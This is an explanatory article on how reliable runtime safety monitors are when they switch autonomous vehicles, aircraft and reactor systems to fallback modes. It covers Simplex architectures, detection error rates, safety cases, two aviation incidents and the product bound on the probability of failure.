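# How reliable are the runtime safety monitors that switch autonomous systems to fallback modes?

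## What a runtime safety monitor does

A runtime safety monitor checks an autonomous system during operation and switches it to a simpler or more cautious behaviour, called the fallback mode, when a condition needed for safety no longer holds. A monitor on a driverless car may command full braking when the car comes too close to an obstacle. One on an aircraft may warn the crew or cut off a subsystem that has started to behave incorrectly. The monitor checks the controller, which does the driving or flying and is usually far more complex than the monitor. A switch determines which component's commands reach the brakes or the control surfaces. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this arrangement a monitored architecture and the controller its operational channel.

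*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulates a driverless car controlled by one large neural network, a program that has learned to turn sensor data into driving commands. A separate monitor, which contains no machine learning, has its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The monitor compares two successive lidar scans to follow objects and estimate their speed relative to the car. Its only possible response is emergency braking, which it triggers if the controller lets the car cross the minimum safe distance to something ahead. Such a car is intended for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which together form its operational design domain. Claims about the car's safety, or about its monitor, hold only inside that domain.

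### One intervention, step by step

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a braking monitor for a research vehicle in Munich. The description is detailed enough to follow what happens if a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van while the car is doing 30 km/h and the neural network fails to react.

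The monitor first scans the road with a lidar mounted low on the front of the car, ten times a second in the simulations. It also receives the path that the controller plans to drive and uses it to work out the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width that the corners need in a tight turn. It discards every laser return from outside this strip, groups the rest into objects and matches each object with its position in the previous scan. Because the monitor relies on the controller's planned path, it is well separated from the controller but not fully independent of it.

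The monitor then checks distances. It computes how much road the car needs in order to stop:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *b*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes take effect, *a* the deceleration the brakes can produce and *b* a safety buffer. Pan and colleagues set *a* at 7.5 m/s², so the middle term is 4.6 metres at 30 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a buffer of half a metre, both chosen here for illustration, the car needs about 7.6 metres.

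When an object first becomes visible, the monitor brakes if the object lies inside the stopping zone on two successive scans, or at once if it is already very close and blocks enough of the path. After a few scans, the monitor has a usable estimate of the object's motion and switches to a different test. It checks whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives and whether the last useful moment for braking has come. Both conditions must normally hold on three scans in a row before the monitor brakes. This repetition keeps one noisy measurement from stopping the car, but at 30 km/h the car travels another 0.8 metres during each extra scan.

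The monitor has authority over the service brake, and its command stops the car whatever the controller had planned. The fallback manoeuvre is full braking, which should bring the car to a standstill. A driverless vehicle's fallback aims to reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, since a car that stops abruptly in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Some designs let the monitor return control to the complex controller once the danger has passed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe such a design in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, and warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the handover isn't carefully designed.

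### Why engineers add a monitor

Engineers add a monitor because the methods they use for other critical software cannot show that the controller is safe. Those methods compare a program with its specification, but Terrosi and colleagues point out that a neural network has no explicit design derived from a specification. Developers also retrain the network often, and retraining leaves no record of changes that a reviewer could check. Road testing is not enough either, because driverless cars must have accident rates so low that engineers could not demonstrate them simply by counting accidents over any feasible mileage.

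*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls learned components inherently unverifiable. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the paper cites methods for proving properties of neural networks, though it says these methods do not scale to the large networks that modern autonomous vehicles use.

If a checker is simple enough, it may be possible to prove guarantees about its behavior. Bansal and colleagues build on a lidar obstacle detector with no learned parts. Earlier work had proved that this detector will find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller to be covered by the guarantee. Because stopping distance grows with speed, the formula also gives the maximum speed at which the car is guaranteed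 to stop for an obstacle of a given height. The guarantee is narrow because the detector registers that something is there but not what it is. In the original design, its only response was a full stop, which can slow the car's progress considerably even when the neural network is working well.

A monitor's simplicity is also relative. The Munich monitor runs on modest embedded hardware, but someone still has to show that its geometric filter, its object tracker and its three separate routes to a brake command, each with its own thresholds, all work.

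### The Simplex architecture

The pattern of backing up a complex controller with a simple one comes from control engineering, where it is called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s because factories and armed forces were keeping outdated software for fear that a faulty upgrade could halt operations. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never installed a process improvement that had worked in a pilot, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the old majority outvoted the improvement, and if they upgraded the majority, a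 bug in the new version brought down the whole system.

Simplex let the new software run the plant with a trusted safety controller on standby. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and hazardous states between the two. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap state. For a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put any kind of bug into the control software while it ran. They report that the bugs could not degrade the control.

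*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast sorting routine that nobody has managed to verify runs first. A small verified routine checks that the output is in order, and if the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified routine sorts the list instead. The scheme works because checking a list is much easier than sorting it quickly.

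In physical control, often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. The Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the command would keep the system within the range of states where it remains stable. It rejects any command that might take the system out of that range and allows the rest. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a second controller based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

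Timing matters as much as detection because the fallback mode has to take over while it can still succeed. Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to neural networks that controlled a pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they derived the switching boundary by estimating the set of states from which the safe controller could restore balance. The safe controller does not have to do the complex controller's job and may simply stop the machine.

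### Reactors and vehicles

Much of the theory about the reliability of such systems began with nuclear power, and a reactor's protection system differs from a vehicle's monitor in ways that affect the reliability figures. Littlewood and Rushby use the British plant Sizewell B as their example. Its primary protection system is software of about 100,000 lines, its secondary system is simpler and hard-wired, and either one can shut the reactor down. Both are idle most of the time, until there is a demand, which is a situation in which a safety system should act. The natural measure of such a system is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a demand picked at random from real operation. The primary system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no higher than one in a thousand.

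A reactor also has a safe state, shutdown, that the protection system can reach at any moment. As a further safeguard, Canadian regulators require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

A vehicle's controller, by contrast, works all the time, and it creates a demand on the monitor each time it is about to do something dangerous that the monitor ought to stop. The controller's failures, and those of the vehicle as a whole, therefore occur at a rate per hour or per kilometre. A vehicle also does not always have a safe state nearby. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. Littlewood and Rushby observe that an alarm from a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which may still be dangerous, so some larger system has to make up for what is missing. On an airliner,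 that can be a second computer or the crew. Cars at Level 4 and above on the industry's scale of driving automation have no human to fall back on, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, so the fallback mode has to handle the situation alone.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail by not acting when it should (a missed detection) or by acting when it should not (a false alarm). Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures. Pan and colleagues counted both in 200,000 simulated encounters in which a target about the size of a pedestrian crossed the path of a car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h. They excluded 93,840 encounters in which the car would have hit the target even if it had braked at the first scan that could show it. The rest divide as follows.

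| | Monitor commands braking | Monitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision ahead, avoidable by prompt braking** | 26,276 (correct intervention) | 8,387 (missed detection) |
| **No collision ahead** | 799 (false alarm) | 70,698 (correct silence) |

The monitor missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and raised a false alarm in 1.1% of the harmless encounters. Neither rate can be worked out from the other. For example, a monitor that never braked would raise no false alarms but miss every avoidable collision. Pan and colleagues tuned theirs to keep needless stops rare, reasoning that the controller will deal with any pedestrian who is visible for long enough. That may be true, but their simulation had no controller, so its results don't show whether a controller would have handled the crossings the monitor missed.

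Missed detections and false alarms also differ in their consequences. A missed detection in this setting means the car hits a pedestrian. A false alarm usually means a jolt and a delay, but it can be much worse. In May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor misclassified the aircraft's violent rolling as faulty data, registered a data link failure and reset the link. The main instrument displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its severity, and add the two products to get the risk.

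False alarms are a bigger problem in real traffic than the table suggests, because nearly two thirds of the simulated encounters were on course for a collision and real encounters almost never are. If one real crossing in 10,000 called for emergency braking, a monitor with these error rates would stop the car needlessly about 150 times for every justified stop. The true ratio would probably be lower, since the harmless encounters in the simulation included many near misses, but it would still be too high for most passengers to accept.

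The rate of missed detections depends heavily on the kind of demand. When the hazard was a braking car ahead, which the monitor had already been tracking, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. If 90% of demands were of this kind and 10% were sudden crossings, the monitor's probability of failure on demand would be about 2.5%. With the proportions reversed, the same software would fail on about 22% of demands.

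A correct alarm may also come too late to prevent an accident. In the crossing encounters, the brake command came on average only 0.35 seconds before impact. Coverage takes this into account by measuring the share of the accidents a controller would otherwise cause that the monitor and the fallback mode together prevent. This measure puts the 93,840 hopeless encounters back into the total, and the monitor's coverage of the simulated crossings can hardly exceed 20%, although the table alone might suggest 76%.

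The attraction of coverage is that it seems to turn one impossible measurement into two feasible ones:

accidents per km = accidents per km without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

According to Terrosi and colleagues, a monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the controller creates, and those change when the controller does. They therefore call it an illusory shortcut to estimate a system's crash rate from the monitor's coverage instead of driving the tens of millions of kilometres needed to measure it. By this shortcut, a controller that would crash once in a million kilometres on its own would crash once in ten million with a monitor of 90% coverage.

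All these numbers can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, drew up templates for such arguments. The templates combine claims, the evidence for each claim, the reasoning that connects the two, and "defeaters", which are explicit reasons for doubting a step. The safety case for the car with the lidar monitor might include the claim that the car will hit pedestrians less often than a human driver would, based partly on the monitor. A reviewer could object that nobody has tested the lidar in heavy rain, or that the tests included too few pedestrians crossing suddenly. The makers might answer with a probability of failure on demand, a figure for coverage, or the bolder claim that the monitor is so simple that it probably contains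 no dangerous fault. They would need to justify the number they put on any of these.

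## How the conditions a monitor checks are taken from the safety case

Before engineers can estimate how reliable a monitor is, they have to decide what it should check. Littlewood and Rushby advise against checking the controller's software against its requirements, even though these are already written down in detail. Developers of critical software test it so thoroughly against its requirements that it nearly always meets them, so a monitor that repeated those tests in operation would seldom find anything. The remaining faults are often in the requirements themselves, and the software can then do exactly what its developers specified while the system heads for an accident.

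Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's conditions directly from the safety case, because a component can meet its own requirements while the whole system is unsafe. For example, a driverless car's tracking software might have to send out an updated list of nearby objects every tenth of a second, and it could do so with a list that leaves out a pedestrian. The car's safety case might claim that the car always has enough clear road ahead to stop. If a monitor detects that this is no longer true, something is wrong, whichever component is to blame. Littlewood and Rushby accept that such a monitor would be superfluous if the safety case were sound, because the controller would then already satisfy every claim, but the monitor is meant to protect against errors in the safety case.

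### Runtime certification

The recommendation builds on Rushby's earlier proposal in *Runtime Certification* (2008). Authorities have traditionally certified a system before it enters service, judging that its use in a given setting will not create unacceptable risks. Rushby suggested that monitors could supply some of the evidence for that judgement while the system runs. This would supplement the earlier checks and extend them to circumstances that nobody had anticipated, such as an aircraft flying with major structural damage.

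The proposal treats the steps of a safety case as theorems of the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

Here *S* is the design, *R* is the safety claim and the *A*s are assumptions, for example about the brakes or the weather. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from the terms on its left. Engineers can check this reasoning once, before the car goes on sale, but they cannot know in advance that every assumption will hold on a given drive. A monitor can check some of the assumptions during the drive. Rushby expected broken assumptions to be the main reason certified software fails.

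A broken assumption is not always dangerous, because the car may not be relying on it at that moment, so the response can range from a log entry to a full fallback. Some assumptions are impossible to monitor. Rushby's example is a Boeing 777 flying near Perth, Australia, in August 2005, when the unit supplying its autopilot with air and motion data restarted. Two of the unit's accelerometers were faulty, but the restart routine worked correctly only if at most one was faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. No monitor could have checked the assumption directly, because there is no dependable way to detect every faulty accelerometer.

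For such cases, Rushby suggests looking for unusual behaviour instead. Engineers record how the program behaves during testing, including the order in which it executes its steps, and the monitor raises an alarm if the program departs from that record. An alarm may only mean that the testers never tried that situation, so logging the alarm may be wiser than stopping the car.

The conditions a monitor checks also need deadlines. A monitor can easily check that "the fuel pumps run at least once an hour." If the condition is only that "the pumps will eventually move the fuel," the monitor can never find it broken, because the pumps might still start later.

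### A worked example: driving into fog

The braking car from Munich can show how engineers get from a claim in the safety case to a fallback. The figures below for the fog, the threshold and the gentle braking are illustrative.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The car does not hit obstacles standing in its path |
| Assumption behind the claim | The lidar detects such obstacles from farther away than the car needs to stop |
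| Measurable quantity | The longest distance at which the lidar still gets steady reflections from the road and roadside |
| Threshold | 15 metres |
| Time allowed | 2.4 seconds to confirm the problem and slow down |
| Fallback mode | Slow to 15 km/h, and stop at the roadside if the range drops below 5 metres |

At 30 km/h, the car needs about 7.6 metres to stop. It covers another 2.5 metres while the braking monitor waits for three lidar scans, so the lidar has to detect an obstacle from at least 10.1 metres away. If engineers set the alarm threshold at 10.1 metres, the assumption that the lidar can detect obstacles from that distance would already be failing when the alarm came.

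Suppose instead that the threshold is 15 metres and that the fog cuts the lidar's range by two metres every second. The range then takes 2.4 seconds to fall from 15 to 10.1 metres. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 2.1 of those seconds to slow the car to 15 km/h, where a range of 4.2 metres is enough. About a third of a second remains, just enough for three scans to confirm that the range has dropped. A higher threshold would give the monitor more time but would also slow the car in light mist.

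The weakest step in this chain is choosing the measurable quantity. White road markings reflect laser light better than a dark coat does, so the lidar may detect the markings at 15 metres and miss a pedestrian at 10. Wet asphalt can have the opposite effect, making the range look short in clear air because it scatters the light away from the sensor.

### Operating conditions, perception and distance

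Bloomfield and colleagues divide monitors into guards on the environment, on the health of the learned component and on the system's behaviour. The fog monitor is an environmental guard because it detects that the car is leaving its operational design domain. Some departures are easy to detect, such as when a light sensor establishes that it is too dark to fly a drone. Subtler ones, such as a style of road sign missing from the training data, may require the monitor to combine many inputs, and developers often use learned detectors for them. Bloomfield and colleagues exclude machine learning from the guards in their own template because it could make the guards unverifiable.

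A health guard checks whether the perception system is working as the safety case assumes. One method makes small changes to a camera image and checks whether the network's output changes. If it does, the output deserves little confidence. A stable output may still be wrong, because a network can make the same mistake consistently on an object unlike anything in its training data. Another method compares each sensor's output with what the car's model of its surroundings predicts. If only the front cameras differ from the prediction, low sun may be dazzling them. If most sensors differ, something in the scene has probably changed.

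The Munich monitor's safe-distance check is a behaviour guard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a more elaborate set of distance rules, defines how each road user must behave so that no accident happens if everyone complies. It normally runs on the output of the car's main perception system, so it cannot check the distance to a pedestrian that system misses. The guards also depend on each other. A speed or distance that is safe on a dry road may be unsafe in rain, so a behaviour guard needs information about the weather.

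### The fuel warning on G-VATL

On 7 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 (registration G-VATL) left Hong Kong for London with 311 people on board. Its engines drew fuel from four inner wing tanks, and two identical computers were supposed to keep these topped up from the other tanks. One computer was the master, and the other would take over if its health rating became better than the master's.

*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructs the failure. At 19:34 UTC, about three hours into the flight, the master computer lost its ability to command the pumps and valves and, most probably, to send warnings. The second computer did not take over, probably because its health rating was even lower than the master's, but it kept supplying fuel quantities to the displays. The pilots looked at the fuel page six times over the following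 hours, never for much more than 12 seconds. The total was correct, but the fuel was in the wrong tanks. At 03:28 the tank feeding one engine ran dry and the engine lost power. Twelve minutes later a second engine began to run down, and the captain saved it by opening the valves that connect the fuel supplies. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines, with almost 23 tonnes of fuel on board.

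A separate device would have signalled low fuel when between 704 and 840 kilograms remained in the tank. At the rate the tank was emptying, that was more than 20 minutes before the engine failed. But the aircraft's warning computers ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them still appeared to be working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer can calculate the level more accurately than the separate device.

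Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the backup monitored the wrong condition. Low fuel in an engine's tank is a late and unreliable sign that the fuel system has broken down. A safety case would surely specify how the fuel should be distributed among the tanks, and a monitor of that distribution could have raised the alarm early in the flight. Rushby's hourly limit on the pumps would have expired at about 20:34, although a fixed limit might also cause false alarms on a normal flight once the centre tank was empty.

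The investigators' timeline complicates this conclusion, because the A340 already had a check on fuel distribution. A warning was due at 19:41, when an inner tank fell below 17,200 kilograms while there was still fuel in the centre tank. The condition was a good one, but the crew never received the warning because it had to come from the master fuel computer, which also ran the function being checked. The cruder low-fuel signal would probably have been enough if the warning computers had not suppressed it. The AAIB reasoned that the crew would then have transferred the fuel by hand.

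The investigators recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning. Airbus developed new wiring and software for this, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) covered modifications to the fuel and warning computers. European rules at the time required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners.

### The blank displays on Flight 903

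American Airlines Flight 903, the A300 whose displays went blank in May 1997, had a different problem. As it approached Miami, the crew believed the automatic throttle was holding the speed at 210 knots, but it was off. After the aircraft levelled out at 16,000 feet, its speed fell to about 170 knots and it stalled, rolled steeply to both sides and dropped more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

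The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators to the aviation regulator, attributes the loss of the displays during this descent to a reset of the computers that draw them, whereas Littlewood and Rushby describe the reset of a data link. The computers checked incoming data for implausible changes. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they restarted and tested themselves, on the assumption that no airliner rolls that fast and the data must be wrong. Flight 903 did roll that fast, and the captain reported losing the displays for two to three seconds. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

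The NTSB (1997) blamed the crew for letting the aircraft get too slow and then failing to recover properly from the stall. The monitor did not cause the accident, and the standby instruments kept working, but the monitor removed the pilots' main source of information when they most needed it. It did this without malfunctioning, because the condition it checked was a good sign of faulty data in ordinary flight but a very poor one during a stall.

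Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" to mean how well a monitored condition matches the event it stands for. They treat fidelity as a matter of reliability, not perfection, because the match varies from one situation to the next. Suppose a monitor's code contains no faults, but its condition picks out only 90 of every 100 dangerous situations. The monitor will miss the other ten, and proving more about its code will not help. A claim that a monitor is probably perfect covers only the check itself, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the condition is a good sign of danger.

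Sometimes a good enough condition may not exist. For Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the data available to that subsystem. They would have preferred to change the design, for example by adding checksums to detect messages altered between computers. The NTSB asked for a narrower fix, a software change to prevent the reset during an upset.

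### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that the difficulty is general for driverless cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. They also want it to be tolerant, intervening only when the controller's action is really dangerous, and sensitive, preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties, because telling real dangers from harmless objects takes complex perception software that nobody can verify.

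The main example is snow, which lidar picks up as reflections from the flakes. A simple monitor might brake whenever the share of laser points close to the car exceeds a threshold. A threshold low enough to catch a motorcycle may also make the car brake for snow, while one high enough to ignore snow may let the car hit the motorcycle. An algorithm that recognises snowflakes would solve the problem, but someone would then have to verify it.

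The Munich monitor, which is tolerant but not very sensitive, and the proven lidar detector that could only order a full stop both fit this pattern. Two examples don't prove that a simple monitor can't be both tolerant and sensitive, and Jackson and colleagues also argue from plausibility. A simple monitor might well be both on a slow shuttle that runs on a fenced track with no snow. The argument is much stronger for open roads in all weathers.

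Their way out is to make the controller prove its case. Before the car drives on, the controller has to send the monitor a "certificate" containing the proposed action and a selection of lidar points that show the road is clear. The lidar signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can choose points but not invent them. It uses whatever complex software it likes to leave out the snowflakes. The monitor then checks that

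- every point is at least the stopping distance away,
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

Each point shows that a laser beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. If the gaps between points are small enough, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be closer than the stopping distance. If the controller wrongly discards the points on an obstacle, it leaves a hole in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

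Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. The car kept going through confetti that stood in for snow, and the monitor rejected the certificate when they set the controller to ignore plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The monitor was 32 lines long, and they proved it correct by hand. They compare this with 2,162 lines for the controller, but 2,064 of those belong to two software libraries, and the other 98 were written specifically to generate certificates. The tests show that the scheme can work, but the paper doesn't report rates of missed detections or false alarms.

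The scheme makes the monitor much easier to verify, but choosing the largest permitted gap between points still involves a tradeoff between tolerance and sensitivity. A small limit makes the car stop when heavy snow leaves holes in the data, while a large one allows a thin or low obstacle to fit between the points. On a lidar whose beams are two degrees apart, for instance, neighbouring rows of points are about 27 centimetres apart at 7.6 metres and more than a metre apart at 30 metres.

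Tolerance now also depends on the unverified controller, because a bug that spoils the certificate will stop the car on an empty road. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. It judges each certificate separately and does not track movement, so a certificate for a clear lane does not rule out a pedestrian who is about to step into it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, but reply that the limits narrow what the monitor guarantees without making the guarantee less credible. That is true, but the safety of people in front of the car depends on how much the monitor guarantees.

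### Keeping the argument and the monitor connected

A safety case for a real vehicle contains many claims about parts built by different teams, so engineers have developed several ways to track which monitor belongs to which claim. One is the safety contract, which states what a component guarantees and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. For example, a perception module might be guaranteed to detect pedestrians up to 40 metres away as long as its camera lens is clean and it is not raining hard. These assumptions then become the conditions that a monitor checks.

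Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let the vehicle evaluate such contracts while it is driving. Engineers define several guarantees in advance, each with its own conditions, and the vehicle applies the strongest one whose conditions currently hold. If rain reduces the guaranteed detection range from 40 metres to 20, the car can slow down to match. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes digital dependability identities, which serve a related purpose, as a tool for linking parts of a safety argument to parts of the system's architecture. An engineer who changes a sensor can then find the claims that depend on it, though neither this method nor ConSerts can reveal undocumented assumptions.

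Safety performance indicators are measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case and its assumptions hold in practice. Some are useful only across a whole fleet. For example, if the safety case claims that cars rarely detect pedestrians late, the operator can count how often cars first detect a pedestrian at short range. A rising count would show over weeks that the claim is false, but it could not stop a particular car in time.

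Schubert and colleagues use an example to show how hard it is to use such an indicator while driving. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that a car approaching a pedestrian crossing fails to detect someone. The car cannot measure this because it has no record of the people it missed. The specialists who built the perception system may therefore suggest substitutes, such as how much several versions of the network disagree, or the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. These are all related to missed detections but do not count them directly. Each substitute raises the same question of fidelity as Flight 903, and engineers have to answer it with data from situations in which they know where the pedestrians were.

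Schubert and colleagues drew on autotech.agil, a German research project with four prototype vehicles. Teams there often did not know what information other teams needed from them to monitor performance. The project led to a process in which safety engineers start with the safety case's claims and ask what would show that one of them was failing, while specialists in each function start with the faults they know about. A coordinator combines the results and records why the team chose each indicator.

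It is harder to find out how companies take monitor conditions from their safety cases. Zoox has described a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of its vehicles' hardware and software, and Waymo applies similar principles. Schubert and colleagues assume that such companies have a defined process for choosing what to measure, but know of none that is public. Unless a company publishes its process, outsiders cannot tell which of its safety claims the monitors check.

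## What it means to say that a monitor is probably perfect

The idea of a "probably perfect" safety component began with the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The plant's primary protection software was too complex for anyone to claim it had no faults, but the hard-wired secondary system was simple enough that someone might have claimed it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby thought regulators would doubt such a claim if it were stated as a certainty, but might accept it as a strong probability. An assessor could then combine this probability with the primary system's failure figure to get a figure for both systems together. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, credits the idea to Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

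### Perfection, correctness and reliability

In this theory, a component is perfect if it will never fail in its stated operating environment, however long it runs. A failure here means only a breach of the safety properties that the safety case assigns to the component. Perfection therefore differs from correctness, which developers judge against a detailed list of requirements. If the requirements for a braking monitor include logging every intervention within a tenth of a second, a monitor that logs them late is incorrect but may still be perfect. A monitor could also meet every requirement and be imperfect because the requirements specify the wrong stopping distance. Littlewood and Rushby apply the definition only to design faults and leave out hardware failures, which they think engineers understand better and can easily add to the model.

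Reliability measures how often a component fails, whereas a design is either perfect or not. Since nobody can be sure which, the assessor states a probability of imperfection, which is the chance that there is at least one demand on which the component fails. It is written pnp, for "probability of not being perfect".

A probability of non-perfection (pnp) of 1 in 1,000 means there is a 0.1% chance that the monitor's design has a flaw, not that the monitor misses 1 hazard in 1,000. Suppose each monitor in a fleet of 100,000 cars faces one demand a year. If the probability of failure on demand is 1 in 1,000, the fleet will have about 100 missed detections every year. If the pnp is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that no car in the fleet will ever miss a hazard. But if the design does have a flaw, every car has it, because they all run the same software. The pnp does not measure how often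 the flaw would make a monitor fail, which might be once in ten years or on every wet night.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, use two urns to explain how the probability of failure on demand differs from the probability of non-perfection (pnp). The first urn holds every demand a component could face, with a black ball for each demand on which it fails, and each new demand is a new draw. The second urn holds every program that comparable teams, using the same methods, might have written for the same job, with a black ball for each flawed program. The makers draw from this urn only once and install that program in every car. The pnp is the chance that the program they draw is flawed, and it depends on the difficulty of the job and the quality of the methods. Zhao and colleagues concede that readers may be less comfortable with the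 urn of programs, since nobody can watch thousands of teams write the same monitor. The pnp of a real monitor will therefore be an assessor's judgement.

A believable pnp supports a reliability claim that does not weaken as the number of demands grows. A component that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure, and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of getting through 10,000. A component with a pnp of 1 in 1,000 has at least a 99.9% chance of getting through any number of demands without a failure.

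A component's probability of failure on demand is at most its pnp multiplied by the probability that it fails on a demand if it is imperfect. Rushby applies this bound to nuclear protection systems, whose makers use very expensive testing to show that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000. In effect, they assume that the software is certainly imperfect. If assessors accepted a pnp of even 10%, testing to 1 in 1,000 would support the same claim.

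### The product bound

Littlewood and Rushby separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and studying the coin further will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge about the world. Someone with an unfamiliar coin is also unsure whether it is fair, and can reduce this uncertainty by tossing it many times. The derivation starts with aleatory uncertainty alone, as if the assessor knew all the relevant probabilities exactly.

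The reactor has a complex protection system, A, and a simple one, B, either of which can shut it down. A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *pA*, and B is imperfect with probability *pB*. There are four cases, depending on whether A fails on the demand and whether B is imperfect.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **A handles the demand** | Safe | Safe |
| **A fails on the demand** | Safe, because B acts | Counted as a system failure |

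Three of the cases contribute nothing to the probability of failure. In the remaining case, B might still work, since a flawed component does not fail every time. But nobody knows how often it would work on the demands that defeat A, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The probability of two events together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the one:

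P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × *pB*

The last step is to replace "A fails, given that B is imperfect" with plain "A fails". Whether B has a flaw was settled when its developers finished work, and it is the same on every demand. It has no bearing on which demand comes up next or on whether A can handle it. In terms of the urns, a black ball from the urn of programs does not change the odds in the urn of demands. The result is

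P(system fails) ≤ *pA* × *pB*

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a pnp of 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

The derivation takes *pA* and *pB* as known, so a failure of A gives an assessor no reason to be more suspicious of B, just as someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing about it from a run of heads. Littlewood and Rushby call this conditional independence, meaning that the two events are independent once the probabilities are given. An assessor who was unsure of *pA* and *pB* could reasonably take A's failure as a sign that the job is hard and become more suspicious of B.

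The argument works only for perfection, because the two "safe" entries in the column for a perfect B depend on B never failing. Having a valid proof of correctness is also a property of the whole design, but the proof shows only that B meets its specification, and B can still fail on a demand if the specification is wrong. A proof is evidence that B is perfect, and the assessor has to decide how strong that evidence is.

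### Why two merely reliable systems are harder to combine

Now suppose that B is too complex for anyone to call it perfect, and that the assessor knows only how often each system fails. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then

*pfdA* × *pfdB* + Cov(*θA*, *θB*)

Here *pfdA* and *pfdB* are the two probabilities of failure on demand, and each *θ* measures how difficult a given demand is for systems developed in that way. The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too.

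An invented example shows how large this term can be. Nine demands in ten are easy, and both systems always handle them. On the remaining tenth, each system fails one time in 100, independently of the other. Each system's overall failure probability is therefore 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gives 1 in a million. The actual probability that both fail is 1 in 100,000, because both systems fail only on the same tenth of demands. The covariance accounts for nine tenths of that probability.

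Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (2013) describes an informal remedy, which is to choose pessimistic figures for both systems and multiply them. In the invented case, doubling both figures would give four in a million, which is still too low by a factor of 2.5. An assessor who knew the covariance could choose the right amount of pessimism, but estimating the covariance directly looks about as hard as measuring how often the whole system fails. The product bound avoids this problem because B's imperfection is a property of the whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next, but it assumes that a flawed B is useless.

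### What the assessor does not know

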